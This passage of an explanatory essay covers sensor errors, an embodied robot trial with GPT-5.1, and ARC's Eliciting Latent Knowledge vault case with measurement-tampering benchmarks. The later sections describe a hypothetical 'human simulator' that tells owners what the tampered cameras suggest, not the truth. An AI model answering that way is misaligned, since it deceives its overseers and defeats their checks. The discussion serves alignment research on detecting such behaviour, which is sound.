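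These are also data checks, since no real puma corresponds to a generated picture of a five-legged one. They show that a model's words sometimes follow neither the object nor the reading, a possibility that people debating the object view and the data view tend to overlook. For example, if a model outputs "hot" because the picture contains a kettle, and the kettle holds cold water, the output is wrong about both the kettle and the reading. These checks can't show whether a model's words follow the object or the reading.

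### Moving, touching and measuring again

A model with a fixed camera on a shelf can't change its view, but a robot can look from another angle. If the cool polished pan reads 215 °C because it reflects the hob, from a new angle it may reflect a wall at 20 °C instead, and the reading will fall to 20 °C. A reading caused by heat in the pan itself would not have dropped like this. Moving doesn't help with the shiny kettle, which reflects a cool room and reads about 29 °C from nearly every side, so the robot has to touch it to check its temperature.

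In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 steer a small wheeled robot to find and touch a toy penguin, in trials run in November 2025. At each step, the model received the latest picture from the robot's camera along with all the earlier ones, wrote a short explanation, and chose to drive forward, reverse or turn. It succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck on a table leg that it could not detect by touch.

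In one trial, the robot drove so far forward that the penguin left the picture. The model wrote that the penguin was probably now to the left, and turned the robot until the toy came back into view. So "penguin" referred to a particular toy that the model couldn't see. Later the penguin disappeared again, and the model noticed a different one in the distance and drove to it. Spinelli and Martins can't say whether the model had mistaken the second toy for the first or just changed its target. "The penguin is visible ahead" was true of the distant toy but false of the one the model had been following.

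When the task was to knock the penguin over, the model made something like an object check of its own. After the robot bumped into the toy, the model wrote that it was too close to see whether the penguin had fallen, and reversed to look. The penguin was still standing, so it struck again, reversed again, and stopped when it saw the toy on the floor. Only two of the five trials at this task were full successes. The whole study has ten trials, all with one model and no comparison, so it shows that such behaviour can occur but little about how reliable it is. The robot also had only a camera, so reversing gave it a better view but no check from a different sensor.

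A different sensor is more useful if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two sensors each call a cool object hot 5% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is this error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong about the same cool object is

$$\varepsilon^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If two sensors are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong at once 0.25% of the time. This rises to about 2.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% if the sensors always fail together, in which case the second sensor adds nothing. Two thermal cameras on one shelf are close to that last case, because the same reflection causes errors in both. A camera paired with a contact probe, like the gripper sensors that Son and colleagues describe, is much better, because a polished surface distorts the camera's reading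 but not that of a settled probe.

A second sensor makes a report easier to correct, but the report may already have referred to the kettle without it. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea distinguishes what a sentence refers to from whether it can be corrected. On this account, a sentence from a bare language model can be about a real thing and turn out true or false once people use it, but the model normally has no way of its own to check the sentence against the thing and correct it before anyone reads it. A camera, a database or a laboratory instrument can provide one. This seems right, and it explains why a robot that checks its reports is more trustworthy than a chatbot even if both describe the same kettle.

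### When every reading is wrong in the same way

If ten thermal cameras around the shiny kettle all use the usual default emissivity of 0.95, they will all show about 30 °C. The readings agree but are wrong, as anyone could discover by touching the kettle. The error is harder to detect when nobody can touch the object, or when something has interfered with every means of checking it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through cameras. The system can predict what the cameras will show, so it presumably has a good deal of information about what happens inside. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the cameras. The cameras would still show a diamond, and the owners would believe theirs was safe.

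The owners want to ask the system directly, so they train it to answer "is the diamond in the vault?" on examples where they know the answer. Two ways of answering fit those examples. The system could report what it has worked out about the diamond, which the 2021 report calls direct translation. Or it could work out what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that as its answer. The report calls such a system a human simulator.

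Both kinds of system give the same answer on every example where the owners are right, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores on those examples. This is the case of $d=0$ again, with the owners' belief in place of the reading. If the training examples include a successful theft, the owners will have labelled it "yes", and the system that tells the truth about the diamond will score worse on it than the human simulator. More cameras make thefts harder to hide, but a human simulator can simulate a person with more cameras.

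*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into four text datasets. Each example came with several measurements of some outcome. The measurements were always right in a trusted set of easy examples, but in a larger set they sometimes all indicated success when the outcome hadn't happened. The task was to separate real successes from fake ones without true labels for the larger set. One dataset was a small version of the vault, with short programs that might remove a "diamond" from a list and might also interfere with the measurements. The methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

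Roger and colleagues could do an object check that the vault's owners cannot, because in the miniature vault they could establish whether the diamond was still in the list. Their second dataset is less convincing as an object check. It consists of stories in which an AI system tries to make a profit or fake one. To save money, the experimenters used GPT-4's answers as both the measurements and the supposed truth. A method that does well on this dataset has agreed with GPT-4 about a story, so this is another data check.

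Researchers doing this work hope that a model's internal states may contain the truth when its answers don't. Studies of vision-language models have since found this to a limited degree. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 2% of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues found that their models' internal activity partly contained the evidence for the right count. *Mirage Probes* applies the same approach to missing images, using classifiers meant to detect from internal states whether an answer depended on the picture.

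A model that answers "four legs" for a five-legged dog is a little like the human simulator, since it outputs what people would expect. But the dog's fifth leg was visible in the picture, whereas in the vault the picture itself is false. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was in the encoder and may never have reached the part of the model that chooses the words. The most important difference is that they could train their classifier because they knew how many legs each animal had. To do the same, the vault's owners would need true labels for exactly the thefts that fooled them.

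The human simulator also shows that a system's answers can refer to the diamond even though they depend only on what the cameras show. After the theft, it outputs "the diamond is in the vault". This sentence tracks the cameras, or rather what people would conclude from them, and on the data view it might even count as true. But the owners asked about the diamond, so they will be right to call the answer false when they open the vault.
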